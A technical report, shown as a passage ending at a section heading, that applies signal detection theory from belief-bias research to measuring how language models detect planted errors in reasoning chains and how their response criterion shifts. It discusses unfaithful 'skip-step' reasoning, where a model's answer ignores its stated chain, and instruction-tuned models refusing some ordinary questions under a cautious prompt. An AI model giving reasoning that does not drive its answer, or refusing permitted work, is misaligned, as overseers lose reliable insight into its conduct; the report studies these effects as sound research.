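The contrast was starker in the first experiment alone. Participants accepted 92% of both valid and invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, but 46% of valid arguments and 8% of invalid ones when it was not.

Belief raised acceptance of both valid and invalid arguments, but researchers paid more attention to the interaction between belief and validity. The gap in acceptance between valid and invalid arguments was 28 points larger when the conclusion was unbelievable. Researchers interpreted this as a change in the quality of reasoning, and they built theories to explain it for almost three decades. On one account, people accept a conclusion they already believe and examine the logic only when they don't believe it. On another, an unbelievable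 conclusion prompts people to search for counterexamples.

These theories measured reasoning ability by the difference between the acceptance rates, which assumes a straight ROC with a slope of 1. If the ROC is curved, people who accept more of everything will show a smaller difference even if they reason just as well.

### The argument over the curve

Dubé, Rotello and Heit made this objection in *Psychological Review* in 2010. In three experiments, people judged whether arguments were valid and then rated their confidence. The researchers used these ratings to draw an ROC for each kind of conclusion. The second experiment produced the usual interaction. The d′ and c values below follow from the published rates. A hit is an accepted valid argument, so a negative c means a bias toward accepting.

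| Conclusion | H | FA | H − FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Unbelievable | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0 |

Subtracting one rate from the other suggests that people reasoned clearly better about unbelievable conclusions than believable ones. Measured in d′, the difference is 0.13, which chance could easily produce with about 300 verdicts in each cell. The criterion shifted much more than d′ did.

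Dubé and colleagues used ROCs rather than single pairs of rates. The ROCs were curved, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions seemed to lie along one curve, with the believable points further to the right. They also fitted a signal detection model that allowed the two distributions to have different widths. Forcing accuracy to be equal for both kinds of conclusion did not worsen the fit, but forcing the bias to be equal did. They concluded that belief bias was only a response bias and that the interaction came from using the wrong measure.

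Replacing subtraction with d′ doesn't guarantee that an interaction will disappear. For the original 1983 results, the rates that Trippas gives imply a d′ of 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones. A single ROC could still pass through both points, but only if the evidence from valid arguments were about 1.7 times as spread out as the evidence from invalid ones.

In a 2011 reply, Klauer and Kellen argued that the ROC is straight for plain "valid" or "invalid" verdicts, which most of the research had used. Their threshold model fitted the older data significantly better than the signal detection model did, and it fitted the data from Dubé and colleagues somewhat better. In the threshold model, belief did affect how well people told valid arguments from invalid ones.

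A threshold process can produce a curved ROC when people give ratings, which supports their argument. Suppose someone recognises 40% of valid and 40% of invalid arguments. They rate the valid arguments they recognise 5 or 6, and the invalid ones 1 or 2, using both ratings in each pair equally often. When guessing, they use all six ratings equally often.

| Ratings that count as "valid" | H | FA | H − FA |
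|---|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The points bend towards the corners even though recognition is all-or-nothing. With a simple yes or no, which corresponds to the middle row, subtraction recovers the true 40%. A curved ROC from ratings is therefore weaker evidence against subtraction than a curved ROC from yes-or-no verdicts under several levels of bias. But an ROC from yes-or-no verdicts is hard to collect from people, because they tend to shift their criterion only a little, which leaves the points too close together to show whether the ROC is curved.

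According to Trippas, Dubé and colleagues responded by simulating data from each model. They found that the threshold model was more flexible, so it could fit well even when it was wrong, and they kept their original conclusion. The threshold model's flexibility is a fair reason to discount a small advantage in fit, but it does not show that the signal detection model is true.

### Choosing between two arguments

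Trippas tried to avoid the dispute about curves by using forced choice. People saw two arguments side by side, one valid and one invalid, and picked the valid one. The conclusions were either both believable or both unbelievable, so a readiness to accept believable conclusions could not help people choose. Any remaining difference in accuracy between believable and unbelievable pairs would have to come from reasoning.

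In the first experiment, the 20 people in the analysis chose correctly about equally often with believable conclusions (69%) and unbelievable ones (71%). This fits the response-bias account, but the second experiment gave a reason for doubt. It included pairs with one believable and one unbelievable conclusion, so people could have chosen by belief alone. They were right 67% of the time whether belief favoured the valid argument or the invalid one. The side-by-side display had apparently removed belief bias altogether, including the part that everyone agreed was there.

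Trippas suspected that people were comparing the two sets of premises, which often differed only in the order of their terms. A later experiment displayed both conclusions but only one set of premises at a time. Accuracy was now 72% for believable conclusions and 77% for unbelievable ones. That result would be weak by itself (p = 0.048), but Trippas, Verde and Handley (2014), in *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, found an effect of belief in all three experiments that used the modified display, and linked it to cognitive ability and thinking style.

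The largest analysis so far favours the response-bias account on average. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen, Dubé and colleagues, 2018) combined 22 studies that had collected confidence ratings from 993 people, using a model that allowed for differences between people, arguments and studies. Discriminability, measured as d_a, was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the 95% intervals overlapped almost completely. The analysis gave a 68% probability that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions, so the data only slightly favour that direction, but a modest difference remains possible.

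That average may hide opposite effects. In one of the studies, 182 people also took a three-question test in which the obvious answer to each question is wrong. Among the 111 who got at least one question right, d′ was 0.91 for believable conclusions and 1.38 for unbelievable ones. Among the 71 who got none right, it was 0.55 and 0.49. More analytical people seem to reason better when they find a conclusion unbelievable, while for the others, believability mostly affects how readily they accept it.

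The meta-analysis also offers evidence on whether a single pair of rates is enough. The evidence from valid arguments was 1.06 to 1.09 times as spread out as the evidence from invalid ones, and the intervals included 1. When the researchers pooled everyone's answers within each study, as earlier work had usually done, the ratio for unbelievable conclusions rose to 1.21 and its interval excluded 1. Pooling had created a difference in spread that did not appear in the more careful analysis.

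They tested this with 125 online participants, without using ratings. On some trials people had to find the one valid argument among invalid ones, and on others the one invalid argument among valid ones. If the ROC is symmetrical, as it is when the widths are equal, both tasks should be equally hard. With two, three and four options, people found the valid argument 64%, 43% and 38% of the time, and the invalid one 60%, 43% and 34% of the time. This supports symmetry, but a straight ROC with a slope of 1 is also symmetrical, so the result doesn't settle the dispute with Klauer and Kellen.

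### The default answer in place of belief

In a corruption test, the default answer corresponds to the believable conclusion. A model may accept a chain because its steps are sound or because it reaches the answer the model would have given anyway.

Most corruption tests make these two explanations hard to separate. Researchers usually start from problems that the model gets right, so the intact chain tends to end in the default answer and the corrupted chain in some other answer. This is like studying belief bias with only valid arguments that have believable conclusions and invalid arguments that have unbelievable ones. If Dubé and colleagues had tested only those two kinds of argument, they would have compared acceptance rates of 86% and 32%, for a d′ of 1.55. With believability held constant, d′ was 0.80 at one level and 0.94 at the other. The two kinds they would have left out, valid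 arguments with unbelievable conclusions and invalid arguments with believable ones, give a d′ of only 0.19. Neither subtraction nor d′ can correct for this. The remedy is to test both intact and corrupted chains with each type of ending, default and non-default, as Evans and colleagues tested both valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions.

The choice of measure also matters when a study compares questions that have strong defaults with questions that have weak ones. In this invented example, a researcher records how often the answer changes.

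| Default answer | Planted error | Harmless edit | Difference in points | Difference in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 3% | 17 | 1.0 |
| Weak | 60% | 23% | 37 | 1.0 |

Subtraction implies that the planted errors had less than half as much influence when the default was strong. On the continuous z scale, they had equal influence in both cases, but a strong default takes more influence to overturn. The difference in z measures this influence, not error sensitivity, because the model gave no verdict on the chain. Wan and colleagues found that models adopted a chain's conclusion less often when their defaults were strong, which is compatible with either reading.

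Subtraction still gives a fair estimate, 17 points, of how many extra answers the planted errors changed on those questions, and anyone who wants to know how often reasoning errors will affect a deployed model needs that figure. But it is misleading to compare it with the 37 points and conclude that the model relied less on its chain.

Pooling obvious and subtle planted errors can distort the ROC, just as pooling people can. Trippas and colleagues worked through a case in which half of the valid arguments are easy to recognise (d′ = 3) and half are hard (d′ = 1), with every distribution equally wide. Fitting a single curve to the mixture gives a separation of 1.88 rather than the average of 2, and makes the valid arguments look 1.32 times as variable as the invalid ones. Analysing each type of planted error separately would reduce this distortion, as would a model with a term for each problem.

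Even a well-measured criterion leaves two explanations of belief bias open. People might require less evidence before accepting a believable conclusion, or a believable conclusion might make the whole argument feel stronger, whether or not it is valid. Trippas and colleagues note that the two possibilities produce identical hit and false-alarm rates, because lowering the criterion has the same effect as raising both distributions. *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias* describes two experiments designed to distinguish them, and Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, favoured a criterion shift.

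For a language model, the difference affects whether the bias is a fault. A model that merely requires stronger evidence of an error when a chain of reasoning reaches its default answer is unduly favoring that answer. But if the model's default answers are usually right, a chain that reaches the same answer is more likely to be sound, and a model that took this into account would be using good evidence. Both models would have the same d′ and the same c.

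## Whether sensitivity and criterion are separable in language models

Measuring d′ and c separately is useful only if a change in bias moves c and leaves d′ roughly unchanged. Three studies from 2026 tested something close to this with models that answered trivia questions, guessed whether a text's author was human, or judged whether a tool would help, but none of the studies corrupted any reasoning. The closest result for reasoning comes from Mazaheri and Mazaheri, whose checkers of written solutions became less likely to report errors after an earlier repair, with no significant change in d′.

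### Temperature changes the answer

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. The model divides its logits by the temperature before converting them into probabilities, so a low temperature makes it pick the most probable token almost every time, and a high one makes unlikely tokens more probable. Because the original logits stay the same, changing the temperature looks like changing the payoffs, which adds no evidence.

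*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this analogy with a pre-registered prediction that temperature would change c but not the AUC. Three models (Llama-3-8B with and without instruction tuning, and Mistral-7B-Instruct) each answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, giving 168,000 trials. The evidence on each trial was the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer. Answers above a cutoff on this measure counted as hits if they were correct and false alarms if they were wrong.

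The prediction failed. From the lowest temperature to the highest, the AUC rose by between 0.071 and 0.146, at least four times the margin Cacioli set for treating a change as negligible. The criterion moved too, from as low as −2.88 to as high as −1.40. The models also got fewer questions right. On TriviaQA, one of the two datasets, the accuracy of the Llama model without instruction tuning fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

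Changing the temperature here changed the answers being judged, whereas in an experiment on people the stimulus stays the same whatever the payoff. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and divides the rest among other cities. At a low temperature it always answers "Paris". At a high temperature it sometimes answers "Lyon", and because that answer has a low probability, it is easy to distinguish from the correct ones. Errors like this raise the AUC even though the model itself has not changed.

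The change in c doesn't fit the analogy either. Cacioli likened a high temperature to a greater readiness to respond, which should lower c, but c rose. The cutoffs were fixed points on the log-probability scale, and a high temperature produces less probable answers, so fewer of them would exceed each cutoff. That raises c without any change in how the models decide whether their answers are correct, and in fact they made no such decision.

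Cacioli asked whether a model's confidence tracks its own correctness, which is a different task from checking a chain of thought. In a corruption test, the researcher supplies the chain, so temperature can't alter it. Temperature would still be a poor way to move the criterion, because sampling a one-word verdict adds noise to the evidence. If that noise had the same standard deviation as the evidence, d′ for checker A from the earlier example would fall from 1.53 to 1.08, and c would move from −0.51 to −0.36. Both move closer to zero because they are measured in units of the total standard deviation, which has grown. If the model reasons before giving its verdict, temperature also changes that reasoning.

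Cacioli also tried system prompts that asked for liberal or conservative answers. The conservative prompt moved c by at most 0.11 and lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25. It also made the two instruction-tuned models refuse 8% to 11% of the questions. An instruction to be careful can therefore change sensitivity and refusal rates as well as the criterion.

Cacioli also found that when the wrong answers were ones the model had generated itself, their log-probabilities were about as high as those of correct answers, or higher, and d_a was close to 0 in most conditions. When the wrong answers were random, d_a was between 1.7 and 3.4. Log-probability partly measures how natural an answer is for the model, so it gives little sign that a mistake the model would make itself is wrong. Wu and colleagues offered a similar explanation for why their models caught planted errors far more often than natural ones.

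### Which curve is wider

In the same experiment, the z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and temperature, mostly between 0.52 and 0.84. Taken at face value, these slopes mean that the evidence from correct answers was much more spread out than the evidence from wrong ones.

A follow-up, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), casts doubt on how general this is. Cacioli added a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B, and found that the scoring program had often marked long correct answers as wrong, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With corrected scores and a different way of grouping the log-probabilities, the slopes on TriviaQA at a temperature of 1 ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 1.18 for the Llama model without instruction tuning. Gemma's was 1.01.

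That Llama model's slope was 0.78 in the first study. The scoring errors do not explain the difference, since the new method gives 1.18 with the old scores too. The first study also fitted the two distributions directly and got a ratio of 1.17, so its two analyses of the same answers gave opposite results for which distribution was wider. Mistral's slope is below 1 in both studies, so the widths do seem to be unequal in some models, but a slope from one method is weak evidence.

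The evidence that sensitivity rises with temperature is also weaker than the first study suggests. The follow-up measured how much of the uncertainty about correctness the log-probability removes, and for three of the four models this barely changed as temperature rose and accuracy fell.

### Telling the model what to expect

Stating a base rate in the prompt does not change the texts being judged. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used this method with six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, each tested before and after post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. The models judged whether German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries came from a human or an AI, and the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%.

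Laubrock used the one-word answers and also gave every text a graded score, the difference between the log-probabilities of "KI" (AI) and "Mensch" (human). These scores produce a full ROC curve. Laubrock converted the area under that curve to d′ and calculated c from whether each score was above or below zero.

Many of the models gave the same answer to almost every text. Laubrock calls a condition saturated when at least 98% of the answers are the same. A saturated model's c is close to the highest or lowest value that the number of texts allows. The chats contained 239 AI messages and 61 human ones, so with the log-linear correction a model that always answers "human" gets a c of 2.64, whether it slightly prefers "human" for every message or is almost certain of it. A prompt could therefore greatly change the strength of that preference without changing c.

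Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the criterion (c) in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards answering "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares. The fairest test of separability comes from the 14 comparisons in which neither condition was saturated. The criterion moved reliably in all 14 and d′ in 3, with a mean absolute change in d′ of 0.10.

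Laubrock also compared prompts that listed the two possible answers in different orders, and prompts with and without a sentence about the base rate. The table gives the average size of the changes, including saturated conditions.

| Change to the prompt | Change in c | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts raised from 20% to 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Order of the two answers swapped | 0.78 | 0.16 |
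| Base-rate sentence added | 0.42 | 0.13 |

This is the best evidence from the three studies that bias can change without much change in sensitivity, but the separation is only approximate. Laubrock found reliable changes in d′ in 3 of 14 comparisons and in 28 of all 72, whereas chance alone should produce about one and four with 95% intervals. The changes had no consistent direction, so they should partly cancel over many prompts, but a single comparison between two prompts could mislead. Most of the models were also bad at this task, with a d′ near or below 0, so we don't yet know whether a d′ of 2 would be as stable.

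The graded scores suggest that d′ changes because a stated base rate shifts some texts' scores more than others. If it added the same amount to every score, the order of the texts would stay the same, and so would the AUC. The shifts were nearly equal before post-training, with a standard deviation of at most 0.33 on the log-odds scale, but afterwards the standard deviation was up to 3.14. Uneven shifts can reorder the texts, which changes sensitivity as well as bias.

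Models may also give a stated base rate the wrong weight. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by 16, so an ideal observer would add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds for every text. Before post-training, the models added between 6% and 51% of that amount. Afterwards, five of the six added 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. A researcher who tells a model that errors are rare therefore needs to measure how far its criterion moves, because the optimal value of c won't predict the shift.

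Stakes can move the criterion too, including in commercial models. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-way tasks, such as deciding whether someone had removed a "the" from a sentence. When prompts described one answer as high-risk, all three models shifted c away from it. Separability requires both this kind of shift and a stable d′.

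### A slope and a crossing point

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters on 1,880 questions about when to act. Each question describes a situation and a tool, and the model must judge whether using the tool is wise. For example, a humidifier helps in a very dry room but does harm in a dangerously wet one, so the correct answer depends on the room's humidity as well as on what a humidifier does.

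A fixed rule gives every question an evidence score, *u*, from −3 to +3, according to how much closer the tool brings the situation to normal. The right answer is yes when *u* is above 0. Dong and colleagues fitted this curve to each model's answers:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*u* − τ)))

The slope, *a*, measures sensitivity. The crossing point, τ, is the score at which the fitted curve reaches 50%, and it serves as the criterion. A positive τ means the model answers yes less often than it should. With reasoning turned off, τ was positive for 18 of the 21 models whose crossing point could be estimated well.

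This design has the advantage of testing every model on the same scale with the same correct boundary. But τ depends more on sensitivity than c does. In the data, τ follows c/d′ almost perfectly, at about −0.09 + 3.22 × c/d′. If two models both had a c of 0.5 but had d′ values of 1 and 2, their crossing points would be about 1.5 and 0.7, so the model with the higher d′ would look less cautious. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why τ drifts towards 0 in larger models.

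The models also distinguished helpful tools from harmful ones but hardly distinguished very helpful tools from slightly helpful ones. The median share of yes answers was 13% at a score of −1, 40% at 0 and 43% at +1, and stayed roughly level at higher scores. A slope fitted to these data mostly measures the size of the jump between −1 and 0, much as an ordinary d′ would.

### A preference for the word "no"

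A model that often says no might need strong evidence before it recommends acting, or it might favour the word "no" whatever the question. c and τ don't distinguish these cases. Dong and colleagues separated them by reversing the question, for example by asking whether using the tool is a mistake, so that "no" means the person should use it.

Let τ_d be the model's threshold on the evidence and *b* its preference for "no". With the original question, the crossing point is τ_d + *b*. With a reversed question, it is τ_d − *b* once the answers are recoded so that both curves show readiness to act. The threshold is therefore half the sum of the two crossing points, and the preference is half their difference.

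| Model | Crossing point, original question | Threshold on evidence (τ_d) | Preference for "no" (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| Gemma-2-27B | +2.50 | +2.80 | −0.30 |

The three models look equally cautious on the original question alone. GLM-4-32B's apparent caution comes entirely from a preference for one word, and its evidence threshold is slightly too low. The other two endorse acting only when the evidence is strong, whichever wording is used. Of the 16 models tested this way, GLM-4-32B and three Qwen3.5 models had crossing points that changed sign under all three reversed questions. Some of the other fits were too poor to interpret.

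The same ambiguity affects error checking. A model that prefers "no" would seem reluctant to report errors when asked "Does this chain contain an error?" and eager to report them when asked "Is every step correct?". A researcher can cancel a constant preference for either word by asking both questions, calculating c for each with error reports as the positive response, and averaging the two values.

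### Moving the criterion from inside

Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion by steering each model along a direction that predicted its own yes and no answers. On When2Call, a benchmark about when to call a tool, steering lowered Mistral-Small-24B's c from +0.39 to −0.13 and raised the share of cases in which it called a tool from 37% to 55%.

That experiment can't show that steering leaves sensitivity unchanged, because the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. On two of four further benchmarks, no strength met this condition for Mistral-Small-24B, so strong enough steering evidently changes sensitivity.

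The claim of no significant change in sensitivity comes from a second experiment. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, then tested them, without steering, on questions not used in training.

| Model | *a* before | *a* after | τ before | τ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | +2.33 | −2.11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | +1.88 | +0.86 |
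| Gemma-3-12B | 0.36 | 0.35 | +2.17 | +0.30 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | +3.47 | +0.19 |

The crossing point fell in every model, although for Gemma the fall was just short of significant. None of the changes in slope was significant. The researchers could rule out a slope change of more than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma but not for the other two models, and Mistral's estimated slope fell by more than a quarter. They had again picked steering strengths that left the original model's sensitivity nearly unchanged, so the experiment shows that the criterion can move by itself, but other ways of moving it may also change sensitivity.

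Reversed questions show that much of the change after training was a stronger preference for the word "yes". Qwen3-8B endorsed acting 30 percentage points more often with the original question but 11 points less often with the reversed ones, whereas a lower threshold for acting would have raised both rates. Some of the change went beyond the word "yes", at least in the two models the researchers checked. On two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, these models moved further towards acting than copies trained to imitate a model that merely favoured "yes".

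### When d′ moves with the criterion

One of these results is a good reason to prefer the AUC or d_a. On QuestBench, which asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, training moved Qwen3-8B's c by −1.99 and raised its d′ by 0.72. Its AUC, which Dong and colleagues calculated from the log-probabilities of the answers, fell by 0.012. From c and d′ alone, a reader would conclude that the model had become much better at the task.

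The z-ROC slope explains the discrepancy. If a model moves along a straight z-ROC with slope *s*, then z(H) changes by *s* times as much as z(FA). Putting this into the definitions of d′ and c gives

change in d′ = 2(1 − *s*)/(1 + *s*) × change in c

On QuestBench the slope was 1.42, so a change of −1.99 in c should raise d′ by 0.69 even if sensitivity stays the same, which is almost all of the observed rise of 0.72. The formula also predicts a fall of 0.13 on CaT-Bench, a test about the order of steps in recipes, where d′ fell by 0.14. On ACPBench, a planning test, it predicts a fall of 0.08, but d′ rose by 0.16. ACPBench has only 170 questions, so sampling error may be the reason.

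The change in d′ depends on how far c shifts. With a slope of 0.8, a change of 0.1 in c alters d′ by only 0.02, and a change of 1 alters it by 0.22. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found shifts of 0.06 to 0.16 with their main wording, which are small enough for d′ to be adequate. A base-rate prompt that moves c by more than 1, as Laubrock's did on average, requires a full ROC. A researcher who can read the probabilities of the two answers can draw the ROC from one run. Otherwise, the model has to rate its confidence.

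### A criterion belongs to a prompt

Laubrock concludes that the criterion depends on both the model and its prompt. In the most extreme example, OLMo 2 before post-training called 89% of the chat messages AI-written with the answer options in one order and 0% with them in the other. A published c therefore means little without the exact question, the order of the options and any information in the prompt about base rates or penalties for errors.

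Rewording alone had milder effects in the experiments by Dong and colleagues. Under five rephrasings that kept the meaning of yes, such as asking whether the tool is "appropriate", at least 15 of 16 models still had a positive crossing point, and the models' order changed little. But the criterion didn't carry over to other tasks. Across 18 models, the correlation between τ and c was −0.01 on the When2Call benchmark, −0.02 on QuestBench and 0.19 on When2Tool. It was 0.51 on BFCL, but this depended on three models. Sensitivity carried over better, with correlations of 0.02 on When2Tool and 0.67 to 0.70 on the other three benchmarks.

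The available responses also affect the criterion. Dong and colleagues tested JEV, a model that returns a probability instead of text, on When2Call. When it judged a statement about whether to call a tool, its c was −1.15, a strong bias toward acting. When it could also choose to ask the user for more information, its c was +0.02. A checker that can only accept or reject a chain might likewise reject many chains that it would mark as unclear if it could.

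## An experiment that would separate detection, reliance and default answers

No published study seems to have measured error sensitivity, reliance and default answers on the same chains. Researchers have already built nearly all the parts needed to do this, and the experiment below combines them. The combination, calculations and predictions are original to this report and untested.

### Splitting the keep rate

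The keep rate is the share of trials in which a model keeps its original answer. It depends on how strongly the model favours that answer anyway (*b*) and on how far the chain moves it (*w*). Both are measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of keeping the answer divided by the chance of changing it. An intact chain supports the original answer and a corrupted one opposes it, so the log-odds of keeping the answer are

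*b* + *w* with an intact chain

*b* − *w* with a corrupted chain

Half the sum of the two log-odds is *b*, and half the difference is *w*. Here are two made-up tasks.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Answer kept, intact chain | 99% | 75% |
| Answer kept, corrupted chain | 93% | 29% |
| Log-odds, intact chain | 4.60 | 1.10 |
| Log-odds, corrupted chain | 2.59 | −0.90 |
| *b* | 3.6 | 0.1 |
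| *w* | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The answer changes on 7% of the corrupted trials in the easy task and 71% in the hard one. Subtracting the changes that occur with intact chains leaves 6 percentage points in the easy task and 46 in the hard one. *w* is the same in both tasks, and the whole gap comes from the stronger default answer in the easy task.

Dong and colleagues used the same algebra to separate a model's threshold for acting from its preference for the word "no". The algebra also matches a version of signal detection theory, based on Duncan Luce's work, in which the evidence follows logistic distributions instead of normal ones. Schwarz (2021), in *The conditional approach to evaluating detection performance*, shows that the distance between the distributions is then the log of the odds ratio, which here is 2*w*.

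The choice of curve matters when the rates are extreme. With normal curves, the difference in z is 0.85 for the easy task and 1.23 for the hard one, so the hard task would show about 45% more reliance. Log-odds suit language models better, because adding a fixed amount to one answer's logit adds the same amount to its log-odds. A researcher who can read the answer probabilities can test this by checking whether corruption shifts the log-odds equally on questions with strong and weak defaults.

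With 500 trials of each kind, the standard error of *w* is 0.24 for the easy task and 0.07 for the hard one, because only about five answers in the easy task change when the chains are intact. Pooling the two tasks in equal numbers gives keep rates of 87% and 61%, and so an estimated *w* of 0.73, although the true value is 1.0 in both tasks. Researchers should therefore estimate *w* separately for questions with strong and weak defaults.

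Running the model on the question alone provides a check. If the intact chain pushes the model toward its original answer as strongly as the corrupted chain pushes it away, the model should give that answer 97% of the time in the easy task and 53% in the hard one.

### Why *w* cannot reveal detection

Like the share of changed answers, *w* is 0 both for a model that repairs every planted error and for one that ignores its chain.

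*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) formally defines two of the possibilities. In stepwise reasoning, the model's final step depends only on the intermediate step, even if that step is wrong. In skip-step reasoning, the final step depends only on the question. A model that checks the intermediate step against the question and corrects it fits neither definition.

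The usual choice of problems makes this worse. Ye and colleagues call it standard practice to keep only problems with correct final answers, and Jia and Mu do the same. The planted error then usually leads away from the model's default answer.

The remedy is to add questions where the default answer is wrong but the model can find the right one by writing a chain of reasoning. On these questions, the intact chain leads away from the default, and a planted error can lead towards it.

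The bakery problem can supply both kinds. In Problem 1, the baker packs 15 rolls in bags of 3, and the model's default answer is 5, which is right. In Problem 2, the bags hold 4 rolls and the question is how many bags the baker needs for all 15 rolls. The right answer is 4, but suppose the model's default is 3 because it rounds down. Inserting the error "24 − 9 = 12" in the chain also leads to 3. The table shows what different models would answer.

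| | Problem 1, intact | Problem 1, "4 × 6 = 27" | Problem 2, intact | Problem 2, "24 − 9 = 12" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the chain leads to | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Default answer | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Model that detects and repairs errors | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Model that ignores its chain | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Model that follows its chain | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Mixture: share of right answers | 100% | 70% | 70% | 40% |

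The detector and the model that ignores its chain behave identically on Problem 1 but differently on Problem 2, whether the chain is intact or corrupted.

The mixture detects errors on 40% of trials, ignores the chain on 30% and follows it on 30%. A researcher could recover these shares from the last row. Following the chain is the only behavior that gives a wrong answer in the second column, so the error rate there is its share, 30%. Ignoring the chain is the only one that gives a wrong answer in the third, so its share is also 30%. Detection is the only one that gives a right answer in the fourth, so its share is 40%. If the three shares don't add up to 100%, the model is behaving differently on the two kinds of question, or something else is changing its answers.

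The answers still can't distinguish a model that detects the error from one that sets the chain aside and solves the problem again in writing. Forcing an immediate answer prevents the second model from doing this, but it may also stop the first from correcting the error. It helps to plant the error where only one easy step remains. It also helps to vary the size of the error, as Yee and colleagues did, to see whether recovery depends on the wrong number.

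### The same crossing for verdicts

The crossing is just as necessary for interpreting verdicts. A model could report an error whenever the chain's conclusion differs from the model's default answer, without checking any steps. It would appear to detect errors perfectly on Problem 1.

The next table adds a chain for Problem 1 with two errors that cancel out, "4 × 6 = 27" followed by "27 − 9 = 15", and shows whether each model reports an error.

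| | Problem 1, intact | Problem 1, one error | Problem 2, intact | Problem 2, one error | Problem 1, cancelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the steps | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Solves again and compares answers | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Compares the chain's answer with its default | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Accepts every chain | No | No | No | No | No |
| Mixture | 0% | 70% | 30% | 40% | 40% |

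(The mixture checks the steps on 40% of trials, compares the answer with its default on 30% and accepts the chain on 30%.)

The chain with cancelling errors identifies a model that checks only the final answer. It contains more errors than the ordinary corrupted chain, so a model that checks the steps should reject it more often. If the model rejects it less often, the final answer must be affecting the verdict.

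Real verdicts will be less tidy, but d′ can still separate the two influences. Suppose a planted error and a conclusion that contradicts the default answer each raise the model's evidence of an error by one standard deviation. With a suitable cutoff, the model reports errors in 16% of the intact chains and 84% of the corrupted ones for questions like Problem 1, a d′ of 2. For questions like Problem 2, it reports errors in 50% of both, a d′ of 0. The average of the two d′ values, 1, is the true error sensitivity, and half their difference, also 1, is the effect of the default answer. This assumes that the errors are equally visible in both sets of questions.

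### Detection in the answers themselves

The answers can also show partial detection, without asking the model for a verdict. If a model notices some errors, corrupted chains should move its answer less than intact ones do. Two parameters, w_intact and w_corrupt, therefore replace the single *w*. An intact chain shifts the log-odds of the default answer by w_intact and a corrupted chain shifts them by w_corrupt, up if the chain leads to the default answer and down if it leads away from it.

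The table shows how often two hypothetical models would give their default answer. The first has a *b* of 1, a w_intact of 2 and a w_corrupt of 0.5. The second has a *b* of 1.75, and its w_intact and w_corrupt are both 1.25.

| | Question only | Intact, towards default | Corrupted, away | Intact, away | Corrupted, towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives corrupted chains less weight | 73% | 95% | 62% | 27% | 82% |
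| Gives both the same weight | 85% | 95% | 62% | 62% | 95% |

An ordinary corruption test collects only the second and third columns, where the two models are identical. It would give each model a *w* of 1.25 and a *b* of 1.75, which is wrong for the first model.

Correct default answers are probably stronger than wrong ones, so *b* is likely to differ between the two sets of questions. If it does, the four chain conditions determine only the sum of w_intact and w_corrupt. The question-only runs are essential because they measure *b*, which makes it possible to calculate both values from each set.

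The model might give less weight to any edited text, so a lower w_corrupt does not prove that it detected the error. This is one reason to use harmless edits in the intact chains.

### Choosing the questions

The researcher would first run each question ten times without a chain and ten times with one. A question has a clear default if the model gives the same answer in at least eight of the ten question-only runs. If that default is wrong, the model must also answer correctly in at least eight of the ten runs with a chain, because otherwise it may be unable to repair an error it has found. The researcher should then estimate *b* from a fresh set of question-only runs, since the runs used for selection will make the defaults look stronger than they are.

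Models may seldom have a consistent wrong default answer in open-ended arithmetic, where wrong guesses tend to vary. Multiple-choice questions and problems with small whole-number answers should provide more cases. Yes-or-no questions also provide many, but with only two options, any changed answer must be the one the error implies.

Questions with wrong defaults are likely to be harder, so the two sets need to be matched, for example by using pairs of questions that need the same knowledge but have opposite answers. Dong and colleagues built such pairs by asking about the same tool in two situations, one where it helps and one where it does harm. A model that ignores the situation shows the same preference for "yes" over "no" in both, so its default is right in one and wrong in the other. The reversed comparisons that Arcuschin and colleagues used would work similarly. Testing several models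 also helps, because the default answer to a question may be wrong for one model and right for another, which allows the same chains to be used in both sets.

### Editing the chains

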